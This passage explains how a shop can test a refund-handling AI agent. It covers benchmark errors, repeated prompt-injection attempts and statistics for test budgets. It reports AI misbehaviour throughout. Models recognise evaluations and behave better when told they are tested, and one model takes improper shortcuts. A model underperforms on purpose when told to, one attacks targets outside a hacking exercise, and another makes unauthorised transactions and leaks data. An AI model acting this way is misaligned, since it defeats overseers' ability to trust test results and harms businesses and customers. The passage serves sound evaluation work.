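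Newer benchmarks have similar problems before review. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, reports that a hand check of all 580 planned tasks found 101 (17%) that needed correction, even though software had already replayed the reference solutions. At the same rate, about 130 of the shop's 748 refund requests would need correction, and a perfect agent would fail if its correct work was rejected on even one of them.

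The shop could read the record of every failure and remove any faulty tasks. This catches tasks that wrongly fail good work but misses those that wrongly pass bad work, so the corrected score will tend to be too high. The shop should therefore also review a random sample of passes. For tasks that every agent fails, τ-Emotion-Bench reports that a person with the same tools completed a selection of them, which confirmed that those tasks were possible.

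A test can also be set up incorrectly. OpenAI misconfigured its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and corrected the published scores 19 days after release.

### Attackers choose what to try

The zero-failure formula assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the agent will meet. This may be roughly true for ordinary refund requests, but attackers look for whatever the test left out. If the agent resists all 200 attacks in the shop's fixed set, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate, but that limit applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same source.

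Fixed test sets also go out of date. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier versions of GPT. The older models did worse, as OpenAI expected. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used in training. The shop can do something similar by withholding half of its attacks from the developers.

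Repeated attempts matter as much as new kinds of attack. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In a separate test with 1,810 selected attacks, the security company Gray Swan estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

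The threshold for a security test should therefore state the attacker's effort as well as the result. "No forbidden refund in 40 hours of work by two outside experts, who may adapt to the agent's replies" is clearer than "100% of attacks resisted". Passing this test still doesn't show how often new attacks would succeed, so the daily refund cap has to stay in place.

### Models that recognise a test

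The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is becoming harder to take for granted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning already showed awareness of an evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples at one setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo's scenarios tempt a model to deceive or sabotage, so they may be easier to recognise than a routine refund. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the same problem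 earlier in a model from another developer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often understood when someone was testing it.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. When OpenAI looked only at replayed tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to the 53% across all tasks. Awareness expressed in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result. But OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like tests it saw in training. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

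*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also told the models about the test, and they may behave differently when they notice a test by themselves.

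The effect can be the opposite if a model acts carelessly because it believes its surroundings aren't real. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behaviour.

A simple calculation shows what recognition could do to a threshold. Suppose the agent recognises a share a of test conversations and breaks no rules in those, but behaves normally in the rest. Only the unrecognised conversations provide evidence, so a bound of r becomes

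corrected bound = r / (1 − a)

If the agent recognises 9.6% of the tests, a 1% bound becomes 1.1%. If it recognises half of them, the bound becomes 2%, and the shop needs about 600 clean trials instead of 299 to restore the 1% bound. If it recognises every test, a clean result shows nothing about its behaviour with customers. The shop can't be sure what share of the tests the agent recognises, because the agent may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

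The possibility that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched mainly affects responsibility thresholds, such as limits on how often the agent breaks a rule. A model has less reason to hide an ability to process refunds than a tendency to break rules, although OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests when told to. Limits enforced by software are unaffected, because a payment system with a $50 limit rejects a refund of $50.01 either way.

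The shop can make the agent less likely to recognise a test by building tests from real messages, with plausible names and order numbers instead of "test_customer_1". It can also run the same cases with and without telling the agent that it is being tested. These cases should tempt the agent to break a rule, because if it almost never breaks one, a few hundred runs won't reveal a difference. If the agent behaves better when told, the shop should treat clean test results as too favourable and rely more on permissions and monitoring.

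### The cost of many gates

A good agent with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent must-pass tests has only about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing all ten. To have a 95% chance of passing them all, it would need about a 99.5% chance on each test.

Even a 95% chance of passing is optimistic for a zero-failure test. To have that chance on the shop's 748-request test, an agent could pay wrongly on no more than about one request in 14,600, which is 1/58 of the error rate the threshold allows. The chance of passing every gate is higher when gates overlap, because an agent that passes one is more likely to pass the others. If ten gates always gave the same result, the chance of passing all of them would stay at 95%, but nine of the gates would be redundant.

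Adding gates doesn't make any single gate weaker. An agent at the limit for wrong payments has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, however many other tests it takes. The shop therefore doesn't need to raise the confidence level of each gate as the list grows. A longer list does turn away more good agents, but the shop can reduce that number by merging gates that measure the same failure or by running larger tests that allow a few failures. Loosening a threshold after a failed test would also turn away fewer good agents, but it would let through agents that the gate was meant to stop.

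### Spending a fixed budget

An extra test is worth paying for if its result could change what the team does:

value of a test ≈ chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided by the change − cost of the test

Suppose the shop has $1,500 left to spend before releasing the agent in setting B. The agent has handled 970 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly, and the threshold is 95%. Testing another 800 requests would almost certainly leave it above the threshold, so those tests would have almost no value.

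The evidence on wrong payments is less conclusive. The agent has made none in 300 refund requests, but its true rate could still be almost 1%, more than twice the threshold. Suppose the shop thinks there is still a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 100. Over 100,000 requests a year, such an agent would lose $50,000, which is $30,000 more than the shop would tolerate. Testing another 448 requests would complete the planned 748 and cost $824. It would detect an agent this bad about 99% of the time, so given the 10% chance, it would avoid a loss of roughly $3,000 on average. The shop should subtract something for the chance of delaying a good agent, but the test is probably still worth the money.

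The shop may be even less certain whether customers will like the agent's tone. But if no result would stop the release, it can ask them during the pilot.

The same reasoning applies within a dimension. If the shop wants the most accurate estimate of its yearly losses, and every run costs the same, it should divide the runs between types of request in proportion to

requests per year × loss per failure × √(p(1 − p))

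where p is the expected failure rate. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. The first two terms reflect how much harm failures could do, and the square root reflects how uncertain the result of each run is. For example, suppose setting C has these two types of refund:

| Type of refund | Requests per year | Loss per failure | Expected failure rate | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
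| Small | 90,000 | $20 | 1% | 23% |
| Large | 10,000 | $300 | 4% | 77% |

Large refunds make up a tenth of the requests but should get about three-quarters of the runs. A team that samples requests in their natural proportions would use most of its runs on small refunds. If the agent hasn't yet failed on one type, the team shouldn't set p to zero, because the formula would then give that type no runs. It can instead use the upper limit for p from the runs so far.

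Results published by a model's developer can supply the first guesses. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases and leaked data in 4.5%, despite instructions on when to ask for approval, but took no destructive actions. These results suggest that a shop using this model should spend more of its testing budget on payments and customer data than on whether the agent deletes orders. The rates don't predict how often the model would fail with the shop's customers.
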